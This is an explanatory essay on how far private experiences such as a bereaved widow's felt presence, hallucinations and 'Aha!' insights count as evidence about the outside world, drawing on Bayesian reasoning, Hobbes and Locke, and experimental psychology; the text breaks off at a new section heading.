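# Private inner experience as evidence about the external world

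## What makes an experience evidence for something outside the mind

People often take a private experience, one that only they can observe directly, as proof of an external claim, that is, a claim about the world outside their mind. For example, a vision might persuade someone that a saint is watching over the town, or an inner voice might persuade someone that God wants them to move abroad. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how well private experiences support external claims, and psychologists and neuroscientists have since learned a good deal about how these experiences arise.

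One evening, some months after her husband's death, a widow is sitting in her living room when she has a strong sense that he is there, over by his chair. She doesn't see or hear him. Ratcliffe (2020), in *Sensed presence without sensory qualities*, notes that this bare sense of presence is the most common form of such experiences, ahead of seeing or hearing the dead person. The next morning she tells her daughter, "Your father was here last night."

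Her sentence combines two claims that need quite different support. The first is that she felt a presence, which is a claim about her experience, and she is about as well placed to make it as anyone could be. The second is that her husband was in the room, which is a claim about the external world and could be false even if she is perfectly honest. Mourners move between the two without noticing. Kamp, Steffen and colleagues (2020) review such experiences in *Sensory and Quasi-Sensory Experiences of the Deceased in Bereavement* and put the share of bereaved people who have them at 47% to 82%. They quote a mourner who felt a dead man's company in a car: "He was with me," and then, "It was as if he was sitting next to me really." With "as if," the mourner goes from claiming that he was there to describing what the experience was like.

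Hobbes and Locke both noticed this gap. In *Of a Christian Common-Wealth*, the third part of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes wrote that a man who says God spoke to him in a dream says no more than that "he dreamed that God spake to him". Hobbes allowed that God can speak through dreams, but he thought the man's report gives a listener no reason to believe that God did. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke applied the point to the person having the experience, in a discussion of "enthusiasm", his word for the conviction that one has received a private revelation that needs no support from reason. Locke granted that nobody can deny that a man feels what he says he feels. But he asked whether the man perceives the Spirit of God moving him to do something, or only his own inclination to do it. The man may be right about the inclination and only be assuming that the Spirit caused it.

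Researchers tend to prejudge what caused an experience by the name they give it. A hallucination is a perception-like experience without a matching outside stimulus, so calling the widow's experience a "bereavement hallucination" implies that her husband wasn't there, while calling it an "after-death communication" implies that he was. Kamp and colleagues avoid both terms and use a clumsier but more neutral phrase, "sensory and quasi-sensory experiences of the deceased".

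### Evidence as a ratio

In everyday talk, evidence is a physical thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an object that a forensics expert might put in a plastic bag and label "Exhibit A". Nobody can bag a feeling. But there is a broader sense of the word in which the widow's feeling might still qualify, and it comes from probability theory. An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is:

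likelihood ratio = (probability of the observation if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the observation if the claim is false)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the observation has no bearing on it. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, then tells a person how far to move. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

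posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives the claim before getting the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards.

To illustrate the widow's case with invented numbers, suppose the prior odds that her husband is in the room are 1 to 1,000. If he is there, she will feel his presence with probability 0.9. If he isn't, she will still feel it with probability 0.3, because she misses him, his chair is where it always was, and the house creaks. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so the posterior odds are 3 to 1,000, and the probability that he is there rises from about 0.1% to about 0.3%.

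The widow's feeling is some evidence that he is there, because it triples the odds. Someone who gives it no weight must hold that she would be exactly as likely to feel him whether he was there or not, which is hard to know. But the evidence is weak, and the claim remains very improbable, since evidence can raise a probability and still leave it low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example with real figures. Learning that a randomly chosen American was 75 or older raises the probability that the person died during 2000 from 0.9% to 8.2%. The likelihood ratio is about 10, compared with 3 for the widow's feeling, yet the person still very probably lived through the year.

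A medical test in Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016) shows how much the result depends on the starting point. The test has the same two probabilities as the widow's feeling, 90% and 30%, so a positive result is equally strong evidence. One patient in five is sick, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, and a positive result raises them to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. The widow's daughter, who thinks the dead are gone, and her neighbour, who thinks they often stay near, could therefore agree on the ratio and still disagree about the husband. Doctors can settle the prior for a disease by counting patients, but there is no count of visits from the dead that both the daughter and the neighbour would accept. People can still follow the principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* that a claim which starts out implausible needs exceptionally strong evidence to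 overcome that implausibility.

### The number that matters most

How good the evidence is depends above all on how often the same experience occurs when the claim is false. Of the two invented probabilities, the 0.9 therefore matters less. It is a guess and will probably remain one, since nobody has a sample of rooms where a dead husband is known to be present. But even if his presence were certain to produce the feeling, the ratio would rise only from 3 to about 3.3, because a probability can't exceed 1. Changing the 0.3 can have a much larger effect. If widows felt a presence in an empty room only one evening in a thousand, the ratio would be 900, and the odds would be 900 to 1,000, close to even.

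The probability of having the experience if the claim is false is hard to estimate. If he wasn't there, the feeling that he was could have come from, for example, grief, habit, a draught or drowsiness, and each would produce the feeling at a different rate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probabilities conditional on "none of the hypotheses so far considered" can almost never be calculated. The best anyone can do is count the cases they can find in which the experience occurs and the claim is false.

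The vividness of her feeling adds evidence only if vivid experiences are more often veridical, that is, if they more often present the world as it is. Suppose a third of her feelings of presence are vivid, whether he is there or not. A vivid feeling then has probability 0.3 if he is there and 0.1 if he isn't, so the ratio is still 3. If those probabilities were instead 0.3 and 0.02, a vivid feeling would have a ratio of 15, and a faint one would have a ratio of only a little over 2. She can't tell from the vividness itself whether it works like this, so she would have to find out some other way.

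Locke was more skeptical, writing that "the strength of our persuasions is no evidence at all of their own rectitude". He pointed out that zealots of opposite parties are equally sure of doctrines that contradict each other. At least one side must therefore be both certain and mistaken, and an onlooker can know this without knowing which. This is a good reason to be suspicious of conviction, but Locke's claim goes too far as a general rule, since strong convictions could be right more often than weak ones in some areas of life.

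Repeating the experience also adds less evidence than it seems to. Suppose the claim is now that her husband has stayed in the house, so that each evening is a new test. If she feels him seven evenings running and multiplies by 3 each time, the odds go from 1 to 1,000 to better than 2 to 1. But multiplying this way assumes that the evenings are independent of one another, given the truth or falsity of the claim. They aren't independent, because the same grief and the same chair are there every night, and if they produced the feeling on Monday they will likely produce it on Tuesday. The evenings when she feels nothing also count. By the same invented numbers, a quiet evening has probability 0.1 if he is there and 0.7 if he isn't, a ratio of 1 to 7, which cancels most of the increase from two evenings of feeling him. She could reply that he comes and goes as he likes, or that he is sometimes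 there without her feeling it. Either reply makes the quiet evenings weaker evidence against the claim, but it also lowers the 0.9 probability that she feels him if the claim is true. If that probability falls to 0.3, the feeling is no evidence at all.

Evidence is always evidence for a particular claim, and the widow's feeling may be better evidence for a different one. Ratcliffe points out that an experience can be wrong about the world and still reveal truths about a person's relationships and values. Kamp and colleagues report, tentatively, that widowed people who have these experiences tend to have had longer and happier marriages. If so, her feeling is some evidence about her marriage, whether or not it is evidence about what was in the room.

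### Hits, false alarms and calibration

Psychologists have a standard vocabulary for this. *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of NYU lecture notes, introduces it with a radiologist looking for tumours, but it also applies to a smoke alarm. When there is a fire, it is a hit if the alarm sounds and a miss if it stays quiet. When there is no fire, it is a false alarm if the alarm sounds, perhaps because of burnt toast, and a correct rejection if it stays quiet. The likelihood ratio of a sounding alarm is its hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate. In the widow's case, she is the detector, with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3.

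Suppose an alarm sounds on 95% of days with a fire and on 1% of days without one, in a house that has a fire one day in 10,000 (invented numbers again). Its likelihood ratio is an excellent 95, but when it sounds, the probability of a fire is only a little under 1%, because days without fires far outnumber days with them. It is easy to confuse the false-alarm rate, which is the share of fireless days on which the alarm sounds, with the share of soundings that are false. Here the first is 1% and the second is 99%. The official *Fire and rescue incident statistics, year ending September 2025* gives an idea of the second share in England, where false alarms made up 39% of the incidents that fire services attended and actual fires 28%.

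In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse uses the term "smoke detector principle" for the idea that a well-designed defence will produce far more false alarms than hits when responding takes little effort and missing a real danger would do serious harm. A 1% chance of fire is a good enough reason to get out of bed, but not to believe that the house is burning.

Grief may set a detector in much the same way. *An evolutionary account of vigilance in grief* argues that bereaved people stay on the lookout, mostly without knowing it, for cues that the dead person is nearby. They hear familiar footsteps on the stairs, then usually remember at once that the person is dead. If this is right, false alarms become more common among the people who most want to hear those footsteps.

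The footsteps are useful because the mourners themselves count them as mistakes. Felt presences are harder to classify. Someone who starts from odds of 1 to 1,000 has to treat nearly every widow's report as a false alarm, so for them the share of widows who feel a presence is roughly the false-alarm rate. The neighbour will count many of the same reports as hits, and counting widows can't resolve that disagreement. *Felt presence and its determinants in young adults* lists mountaineering expeditions, sleep paralysis, loneliness and poor sleep among the settings where people sense someone who isn't visibly there, so the feeling evidently doesn't require a dead husband.

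A person is calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about nine in ten of the things they are 90% sure of turn out to be true. Locke asked for something close to this when he said that a lover of truth holds no proposition with more assurance than its proofs warrant. The owner of the smoke alarm can become calibrated by checking the kitchen each time it goes off. After a year, they know how often the alarm means a fire and how often it means burnt toast. The widow has no comparable way to check, so she can be sure on a hundred evenings without ever learning whether she was right.

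### From the feeling to the claim

When a woman tells her daughter "your father was here last night", error could have entered at several steps. First, her brain produced the sense of a presence, and the cause might have been a person, a creak, or thirty years of sharing a sofa with him. Second, the experience came with a degree of certainty, which may be unrelated to how likely she is to be right. Third, she had to examine the experience and put it into words. Her report is the daughter's only evidence, so the daughter needs to know how often her mother would say such a thing if nobody had been in the room.

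Reports of an experience also contain interpretation. In *Bereaved Individuals Attempts to Explain Their Unexplainable Experiences*, one respondent relates that the dead person appeared at home and "came to thank me". The appearance might be an experience, but the purpose is already an explanation of it. Other explanations are usually available. Kamp and colleagues cite research that found both supernatural and materialist explanations of these experiences within one family, and even within one person. Reports also depend on memory. A widow who retells her story at Christmas relies on what she remembers of the evening and of her earlier tellings, and she has very little to remember about the evenings when nothing happened.

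Seeing the chair is an experience in the widow's mind, just as seeing her husband is. Locke began the fourth book of the *Essay* from the premise that the mind has "no immediate object other than its own ideas". The enthusiasts he criticised said they saw their inner light as plainly as the sun at noon, and asked who needs proof that the sun is shining. Eyesight does have a very low false-alarm rate, but the widow learned that by looking at things and by listening to people whom she could also only see and hear. What, then, entitles her to trust her sight of the chair more than her sight of her husband?

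## How the brain produces perceptions without an outside source

The widow sees her chair because light from it reaches her eyes, but at dusk the light alone doesn't determine what she sees. A grey patch on the seat could be a cushion, a cat or a folded coat, and she will probably see whichever is usually there. In the nineteenth century, the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that in all perception the brain uses past experience to infer what is causing its sensory input. Here, a prior is what the brain expects to sense. The widow needn't be able to put her prior into words, or even know that she has it.

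How much should an expectation count against the senses? Rohe, Hesse and colleagues (2024), in *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals*, give the standard Bayesian answer, which is that each should count in proportion to its precision. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a noisy signal has low precision and gets little weight. The percept, meaning what the person ends up seeing or hearing, is then a weighted average:

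percept = (expectation weight × expected signal + sensory weight × sensed signal) ÷ (expectation weight + sensory weight)

Suppose a listener expects a tone in a silent room, and let 1 stand for a tone and 0 for silence. If expectation has a weight of 4 and the senses have a weight of 1, the percept is (4 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 5 = 0.8. If the weights are swapped, it is 0.2. If the listener hears a tone whenever the percept is above 0.5, they will hear one in the first case but not in the second.

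Only the ratio of the weights matters, so weights of 1 and 0.25 also give 0.8. A false percept can therefore come from giving expectations too much weight or the senses too little, as *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* (2018) points out. In a dim, quiet room, the widow could become more likely to sense someone even if she expects her husband no more strongly than she did at noon.

Healthy people often make errors of this kind. Rohe and colleagues showed people short sequences of flashes and beeps and asked them to count one or the other. When a single flash came with two beeps, people tended to see two flashes. Hearing is more precise than sight about timing, so the beeps strongly affected how many flashes people saw, while the flashes had little effect on how many beeps they heard. Smell works in a similar way. Fry, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked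 hallucinations*, note that people say almonds smell sweet, although the nose has no receptors for sweetness. People have eaten sweet things with that smell, so the smell now evokes sweetness.

So the widow's sight of the chair and her sense of her husband could both come from the same kind of inference, but the senses contribute more to the first. In daylight, her eyes send a signal strong enough to overrule a wrong expectation, so if someone had moved the chair, she would see that it was gone. That is a good reason to trust her sight of the chair, but it doesn't apply to a presence she neither saw nor heard.

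### Telling imagined things from real ones

Imagining something uses much of the same machinery as perceiving it. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, explain why with the example of someone thinking of buying a couch. To work out whether it will fit through the front door, the buyer pictures turning it, which only helps if the imagined couch moves as a real one would. A brain could keep a second copy of everything it has learned from perception and use it only for imagining, but that would be very wasteful. Copying just the image of the couch wouldn't be enough, just as a photo of a video game doesn't show what happens next. Reusing the perceptual system avoids both problems, and recordings from human brains suggest that the brain does this. The drawback is that activity in the system could then mean either that a couch is there or that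 someone is thinking of one.

Reality monitoring is how the brain decides whether a signal came from outside or was imagined. The brain could rely on detail, since imagined things are usually less vivid than real ones, or on control, since people usually imagine things on purpose. Neither cue is fully reliable. Images sometimes come to mind involuntarily, and people partly control what they perceive by directing their attention. David Hume claimed that people take vivid appearances as real and faint ones as imaginary, which his contemporary Thomas Reid thought was nonsense. The review *Imagery* (2026) agrees with Reid that vividness can't be the only criterion, because people can vividly imagine objects that couldn't exist.

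The psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky ran the best-known experiment on this in 1910. She asked people to imagine objects at a certain spot on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto it. None of them noticed the pictures, and they thought they were imagining what they saw. One remarked, "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real." The participants took something real for something imagined, which is the opposite of the mistake people make when they hallucinate. A natural explanation is that the brain discounts whatever matches an image the person is trying to form.

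Later researchers found weaker versions of the effect, and eventually the reverse of it. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, suspected that repetition was the cause. Modern experiments usually run many trials per person, and once people realise that a real picture might appear, they start looking for one. Dijkstra and Fleming therefore recruited 272 people online and gave each person only one trial that counted. Participants imagined a pattern of tilted stripes while looking at flickering noise, and rated how vivid the image was. On the last trial, a real striped pattern slowly appeared in the noise until it was just detectable, either at the same tilt as the imagined stripes or at right angles to them. The researchers asked whether there had been a real pattern only after participants had rated vividness again.

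Dijkstra and Fleming compared three accounts of how the brain handles imagined and real signals. If the brain keeps them apart, it shouldn't matter whether the tilts match. If it discounts whatever a person is trying to imagine, people should be less likely to call a matching pattern real. If it adds the two signals together and checks whether the total is strong enough, people should be more likely to call a matching pattern real.

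The results fit the account in which the signals add up. People judged the pattern real 41% of the time when it matched what they were imagining and 25% of the time when it didn't. In the matching group, people who called the pattern real had rated their imagery as more vivid than those who didn't (3.12 against 2.16 on average). Most people in this group still took the real pattern for an imagined one, as Perky's participants did. But imagining the pattern made people more likely to call it real, which discounting can't explain.

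People in this experiment might have rated the vividness of the real stripes by mistake, so Dijkstra and Fleming ran it again with 339 new people and showed no pattern at all. Some still said there had been one, and their imagery ratings were higher on average than those of the people who correctly said there hadn't (2.8 against 2.29). This second result is only a correlation, because the experiment didn't control how vivid people's images were. But people gave the ratings before they heard the question about reality, so they can't have adjusted them to fit their answer.

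Dijkstra and Fleming also reanalysed brain scans from an earlier experiment and found that activity in the same regions rose with the vividness of imagined pictures and with the visibility of real ones. A program trained on scans for one kind of picture could tell strong from weak experiences of the other kind only 52% to 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so this is weak evidence that the brain represents the strength of both kinds of experience in the same way.

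*Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) tested whether people who imagine a thing while looking for it become less sure of what they see. Participants looked for faint stripes over many trials, half of which contained real stripes, and rated their confidence each time. In some blocks they imagined the stripes they were looking for, in some they imagined stripes at right angles to these, and in the rest they imagined nothing. Imagining the same stripes made them more likely to say they saw stripes, but no better at telling stripes from noise. The first experiment had 102 participants, and the result held up in a second with 111.

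Participants' confidence shifted along with the error, as if the extra signal had come from the screen. If they had known that their imagination was adding to the signal, they should have been more hesitant about saying "yes" while imagining, but they weren't. The evidence for this comes mainly from a statistical model of the confidence ratings. Simpler tests were inconclusive overall, although in the second experiment people were slightly more confident in their "yes" answers while imagining the same stripes.

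When the researchers asked afterwards, though, many participants recognised the effect. Of the 51 people who answered an open question after the first experiment, 24 thought that imagining had influenced what they saw, 19 were unsure and 8 thought it hadn't. On average, people in the second experiment also said, correctly, that imagining the same stripes had made them more likely to report stripes. But those who believed the effect was larger weren't significantly more affected, and what people knew about the effect in general had no detectable link to their confidence during the task. Similarly, a widow might know that grief can make people sense the dead and still be just as sure that she has sensed her husband.

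### Learned and suggested hallucinations

Experimenters can also teach people to perceive things that aren't there. In the 1940s the psychologist Douglas Ellson repeatedly paired a cue with a tone and then left the tone out, and people reported hearing it anyway. Psychologists call this a conditioned hallucination. Unlike in the widow's case, the experimenter knows for certain when there was no tone and can count the false alarms.

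Results with this method have varied widely. According to Fry and colleagues, one early study found no sign that a tone could make people see the colour it had been paired with, while a later study using other stimuli induced at least one conditioned hallucination in up to 95% of participants. Hypnosis strengthens the effect but isn't necessary. Motivation may also matter. One experimenter told participants that they would keep their jobs only if they judged colours accurately while tones played. They reported more hallucinations than participants in the earlier study, who faced no such threat. But Fry and colleagues point out that the threat may have changed what people were willing to report rather than what they saw.

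Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) tried to overcome this problem with brain scans in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*. They recruited 59 people in four groups: people with a psychotic illness who heard voices, people with a similar illness who didn't, people who heard voices every day but had no diagnosis, and people with neither voices nor a diagnosis. The voice-hearers without a diagnosis gave metaphysical explanations for their voices, so they resemble the people this subject is about.

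People in four groups listened for a faint tone in noise while a checkerboard appeared on a screen. At first the tone often came with the checkerboard, at a volume each person could only just hear. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the tone became fainter and was more often absent. All four groups sometimes heard a tone when none was played. People who heard voices in daily life did this more often, whether or not they had a diagnosis, and were more confident that they had heard a tone. The groups didn't differ when the tone was easier to hear, so the voice-hearers weren't just answering "yes" on every trial.

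During these false reports, brain areas that respond to real tones were more active than when people correctly said there was no tone. This makes it more likely that people really heard something, although a scan can't show what it was like for them. Powers and colleagues then fitted a model to each person's answers. The model included a number for how heavily the person weighted expectation relative to sound, with 1 meaning equal weight. The voice-hearers had higher values, again regardless of diagnosis, as expected from the weighted average at the start of this section.

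An experience with a known brain mechanism can still be accurate, since real tones activate the same areas seen in the scans. The experiment provides evidence that people can hear a tone when none is played, and that some do so more often than others. Those rates were measured for tones in a laboratory, so they can't be used directly in the likelihood ratio for a voice or a presence at home.

Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026) tested whether fear strengthens the effect in a larger study, *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, which paired tones with pictures of spiders or flowers for 447 people online. Overall, people shown spiders heard no more false tones than people shown flowers. Among those shown spiders, people who were more afraid of them seemed to hear more false tones early on, when spiders often came with a tone, and fewer later,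 when they mostly didn't. This pattern only just reached statistical significance, but if it is real, fear made people quicker to learn the link and quicker to unlearn it. As in the earlier work, people prone to hallucinations in daily life heard false tones more often and more confidently. Anxious people heard fewer.

Suggestion can have a similar effect without any training. In *An Experimental Study of "Hypnotic" (Auditory and Visual) Hallucinations* (1964), Theodore Barber and David Calverley asked people to close their eyes and listen to a record of "White Christmas" that nobody was playing. About half of those they hadn't hypnotised said they heard it clearly, and about one in twenty also believed the record had really been playing. Harald Merckelbach and Vincent van de Ven updated the test in *Another White Christmas* (2001). They played only white noise to 44 students and told them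 to press a button whenever they thought they heard Bing Crosby singing the song. Fourteen (32%) pressed it at least once.

It is hard to say how many of the fourteen heard Bing Crosby. They scored higher on fantasy proneness than the other students but weren't more sensitive to social pressure, which counts against the idea that they only wanted to please the experimenters. Merckelbach and van de Ven nonetheless suspected that some of them just liked giving odd answers. If so, the 32% overstates how many people had the experience. It would still be a fair estimate of how many will report it, which is what someone judging such a report needs to know.

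People can also supply the suggestion themselves. In *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) played badly distorted words that became clearer over five steps. Beforehand, people either saw a written word, presented as a speech recognition program's guess, or typed their own guess. The researchers made both kinds of guess match the spoken word about half the time. To make people's own guesses match, a computer generated the typed word as speech and played it to them.

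Everyone held on to their own wrong guesses longer than to wrong words on the screen, and people prone to hallucinations did this more than others. They also did worse than others when the word on the screen was right. Perhaps they just distrusted the program, since the researchers had warned everyone that it made mistakes. But if the finding extends to words from other people, someone who has misheard a voice may get less help than they should from a companion who heard it correctly.

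A readiness to find voices and faces also helps people detect real ones. Pokorny, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Psychosis Risk is Associated with Increased Multimodal Reports of Socially Salient Content*, tested more than 800 young people, many of them at risk of psychosis. Those who saw more faces in crude black-and-white images also tended to hear more speech in distorted recordings, with a correlation of about 0.3. A combined score on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.23 with symptoms such as hallucinations and suspiciousness, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in them. The images were of real faces, mostly hard to make out because they were upside down, and the recordings contained real speech, so the people who reported more were picking up things that were there.

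### Where strong expectations fall short

These experiments suggest that people hallucinate when their expectations are too strong. This simple theory explains a good deal, but several findings don't fit it.

Haarsma, Deveci and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation Cues and False Percepts Generate Stimulus-Specific Activity in Distinct Layers*, investigated where in the brain false percepts start. The visual cortex has several layers. Signals from the eyes arrive mostly in the middle layers, while signals from other parts of the brain, including expectations, arrive mostly in the deep and superficial ones. Twenty-five people lay in a powerful scanner and judged which way faint stripes were tilted. A high or low tone beforehand signalled which tilt to expect. On half the trials there were no stripes, only noise that the researchers had checked for anything resembling stripes.

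People sometimes said they were sure they had seen stripes on these trials. Expectation doesn't seem to have produced the stripes, because the tones that predicted a tilt left a trace in the deep and superficial layers but had no effect on what people saw. The tilt of the confident false percepts showed up in the middle layers, as if the visual system had produced a random burst of activity and the rest of the brain had treated it as input from the eyes. This suggests that some false percepts begin at the input end of visual processing. In a separate online group of 100 people, those who had more of these confident false percepts also reported more severe hallucinations in everyday life. Recently learned tones create only mild expectations, so the experiment doesn't rule out that deeper ones, such as those formed over thirty years of sharing a house with someone, affect what people see.

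The theory also has a logical gap. A person who firmly expects silence should hear fewer false tones, so a strong expectation can't be enough by itself. Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025), in *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, found much the same in computer simulations. They represented a strong prior as slow learning, since someone with a strong prior changes their mind slowly. In studies, people who hallucinate say "yes" more often and are more confident when they are wrong. Slow learning alone didn't reproduce this pattern, but it did when the slow learner also started out expecting a signal. A different model, in which people learn more from sounds that occur than from sounds that don't, reproduced it too, and Buck and colleagues warn that the usual listening tasks can't distinguish between such models.

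Evidence from patients is mixed too. In the flash-and-beep experiment, Rohe and colleagues compared 17 people with schizophrenia with 23 healthy people and found that the two groups combined sight and sound in nearly the same way. The patients gave only slightly too much weight to what they expected. They were on medication and had few symptoms, so people in a psychotic episode might respond differently. Rohe and colleagues also note that earlier comparisons found patients relying on prior expectations too much in some cases and too little in others.

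Expectations that are too weak could also produce voices. When people talk to themselves silently, the brain normally predicts the result and turns down its response, which may be part of why inner speech seems to be one's own. If the prediction is weak, a person's own words could seem to come from someone else. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (2018) describes evidence for both this idea and the strong-expectation theory, but *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* (2020) calls the support for the inner-speech idea inconsistent. More than one process can probably lead to a hallucination. So even if the widow wasn't expecting her husband that evening, as people often say of such experiences, her brain could still have produced the feeling.

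### Inducing a felt presence

Experiments on felt presence are closer to the widow's case, since she didn't hear a voice or a tone. In *Neurological and Robot-Controlled Induction of an Apparition* (2014), Olaf Blanke and colleagues blindfolded healthy people and had them move a lever in front of them. A robot behind them copied the movement and touched them on the back. When the robot touched them as they moved the lever, people tended to feel that they were touching their own back. When the researchers delayed the touch by half a second, some people felt that someone else was behind them. Two found it so unpleasant that they asked to stop.

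Blanke and colleagues think the presence is a person's sense of their own body, felt in the wrong place. The brain predicts what the body's movements will feel like, and a touch that doesn't fit the prediction seems to come from someone else, much as unpredicted inner speech might seem to be another person's voice. In a further test, people judged that more people were near them when the touch was delayed. Fosco Bernasconi and colleagues later tried the robot on people with Parkinson's disease, some of whom feel presences in daily life, and reported in *Robot-induced hallucinations in Parkinson's disease* (2021) that these patients were more sensitive to it.

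Questionnaires about strange experiences can lead people to report them, but people have no obvious reason to connect a half-second delay with a ghost, so suggestion is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two conditions. A bigger limitation is that the experiments used a robot to tap people on the back, and people who sense a presence at home have no such device. The experiments establish that a mismatch between movement and touch can make a healthy person feel that someone is there, but whether something similar happens in grief is a guess.

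### How common hallucinations are

Surveys give a rough idea of how common hallucinations are. In *Psychotic Experiences in the General Population* (2015), John McGrath and colleagues analysed interviews with more than 31,000 adults in 18 countries and found that 5.2% had hallucinated at some point in their lives, excluding experiences in dreams, while half asleep or under the influence of drugs. In *Auditory hallucinations across the lifespan* (2018), Kim Maijer and colleagues pooled studies of hallucinated voices and other sounds and estimated that 9.6% of people had experienced them, with higher rates in children and teenagers than in adults.

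The rates are far higher in bereavement, at 47% to 82% in the review by Kamp and colleagues, though that range includes felt presences, which many surveys of hallucinations don't ask about. Hallucinations are also common in sleep paralysis, in which a person wakes up unable to move. People in this state often sense an intruder in the room or feel a weight on their chest. In *Lifetime prevalence rates of sleep paralysis* (2011), Brian Sharpless and Jacques Barber estimate that 7.6% of the general population and 28% of students have had it at least once. A newer review by Hefnawy and colleagues, *Prevalence and Clinical Characteristics of Sleeping Paralysis* (2024), gives about 30% overall. Not every episode involves a hallucination, so these figures are upper limits on the share of people who have hallucinated during sleep paralysis.

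Reported rates of hallucination depend heavily on how researchers ask and whether people feel able to answer. Orne (1962), in *Hypnotically Induced Hallucinations*, complained that honest reports were hard to get because people who see things that aren't there seem crazy to others and so play such experiences down. That may be less true today, but it still suggests that face-to-face surveys miss some cases.

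These figures show how many people have ever had such an experience, not how likely it is on a given evening. Suppose half of all widows feel a presence at least once in the first 1,000 evenings of widowhood. If the chance were the same and independent each evening, it would need to be only 0.07%. When a widow tells her daughter about feeling a presence, the relevant chance is the 50% chance of at least one such story, because she had 1,000 evenings on which to have the feeling and mentioned the one when she did. The daughter would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 0.07% chance that the feeling must mean something.

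### Seeing without believing

Some people have vivid hallucinations and know that they are hallucinating. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost part of their sight see patterns, faces or whole figures. According to Haarsma and colleagues, this likely happens because the visual cortex gets less input from the eyes and begins to produce activity of its own. Dijkstra and colleagues, who note that patients generally know that what they see isn't real, compare the experience with lucid dreaming, in which the dream still feels real but the dreamer knows it is a dream.

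So a person can have the full sensory experience without the belief that usually goes with it. The widow's case is nearly the reverse, since she was sure without having seen or heard anything. Sensory detail therefore can't be the only thing that makes an experience convincing.

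## When a feeling of certainty tracks the truth and when it does not

Nobody can check whether the widow is right more often when she feels sure, but psychologists can test this in people solving puzzles, because the puzzles have known answers. They study insight, in which an answer comes to mind suddenly and seems obviously right, and call the feeling an "Aha!" experience. Solving a puzzle is very different from sensing a presence, but in both cases people can feel certain before they can give any reasons.

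A typical puzzle gives three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them, in this case "cheese". Some people find the answer by trying one word after another, while others suddenly see it. In 2016, Carola Salvi and colleagues compared the two kinds of answer on word puzzles, anagrams, picture puzzles and degraded images, and found that the sudden answers were more often correct on all four. Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Insight and the selection of ideas*, calculate from Salvi's data that answers accompanied by an insight were correct 92% of the time.

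That figure doesn't show how much the feeling is worth as evidence, since most answers to easy puzzles will be correct with or without it. McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues provide a more useful number in *The Aha! Glow* (2026). They gave 100 people 30 puzzles of the "cheese" kind and had them rate the strength of any insight from 0 to 10 after each answer. Each extra point multiplied the odds that the answer was right by 1.92. If the same person rated one insight three points higher than another, the odds that the first answer was right were about seven times as high, which is strong evidence. In Laukkonen, Ingledew and colleagues' *Getting a grip on insight* (2021), people squeezed a grip-strength meter whenever they had an "Aha!", and the harder they squeezed, the more likely they were to be right.

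Part of the gap in accuracy may come from the answers that people reach without insight. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* (Threadgold, Marsh and Ball, 2018) describes Salvi's explanation that a sudden answer arrives complete or not at all. Someone working step by step can run out of time and guess, and many of those guesses will be wrong.

### The Eureka heuristic

Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues propose that people use the feeling of insight as a mental shortcut for judging whether an idea is right, which they call the Eureka heuristic. Much of the work on a problem happens outside awareness. For example, Edward Bowden found in 1997 that showing people the solution to an anagram too briefly for them to notice gave them more insights. When an answer comes to mind, people can't review the work behind it. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, the feeling of insight reflects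 how well the new idea fits with what they already know, so they can act on it without a long review. The mathematician Yitang Zhang said of his breakthrough on prime numbers, "I immediately realized that it would work", but he needed months to prove it.

If this is right, the feeling is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. An idea that fits well with a false belief should feel just as good as one that fits with a true belief.

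In *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, Wiley and Miller (2026) doubt that an "Aha!" reveals much about hidden mental work. They think people infer it from cues such as how easily the answer came and how pleased they are with it. They gave 377 students four puzzles, including one that involved turning a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving only three. The "Aha!" was strongest among students whose first move was already correct, whereas many psychologists expect it to be strongest in people who start out wrong and then see the problem in a new way. Wiley and Miller also point out that most of the evidence linking insight to accuracy comes from verbal puzzles.

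Ease may matter most when it is unexpected. Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues (2024), in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, had 160 people solve picture-like word puzzles, such as "KNOW LEDGE" for "knowledge gap". People tended to feel a stronger "Aha!" the more a puzzle's apparent difficulty dropped once they knew the answer.

The feeling of certainty may come from a good fit with past knowledge or from unexpected ease. Either can occur without truth, though both often accompany it, so an experimenter should be able to produce the feeling without changing what is true.

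### Making statements feel true

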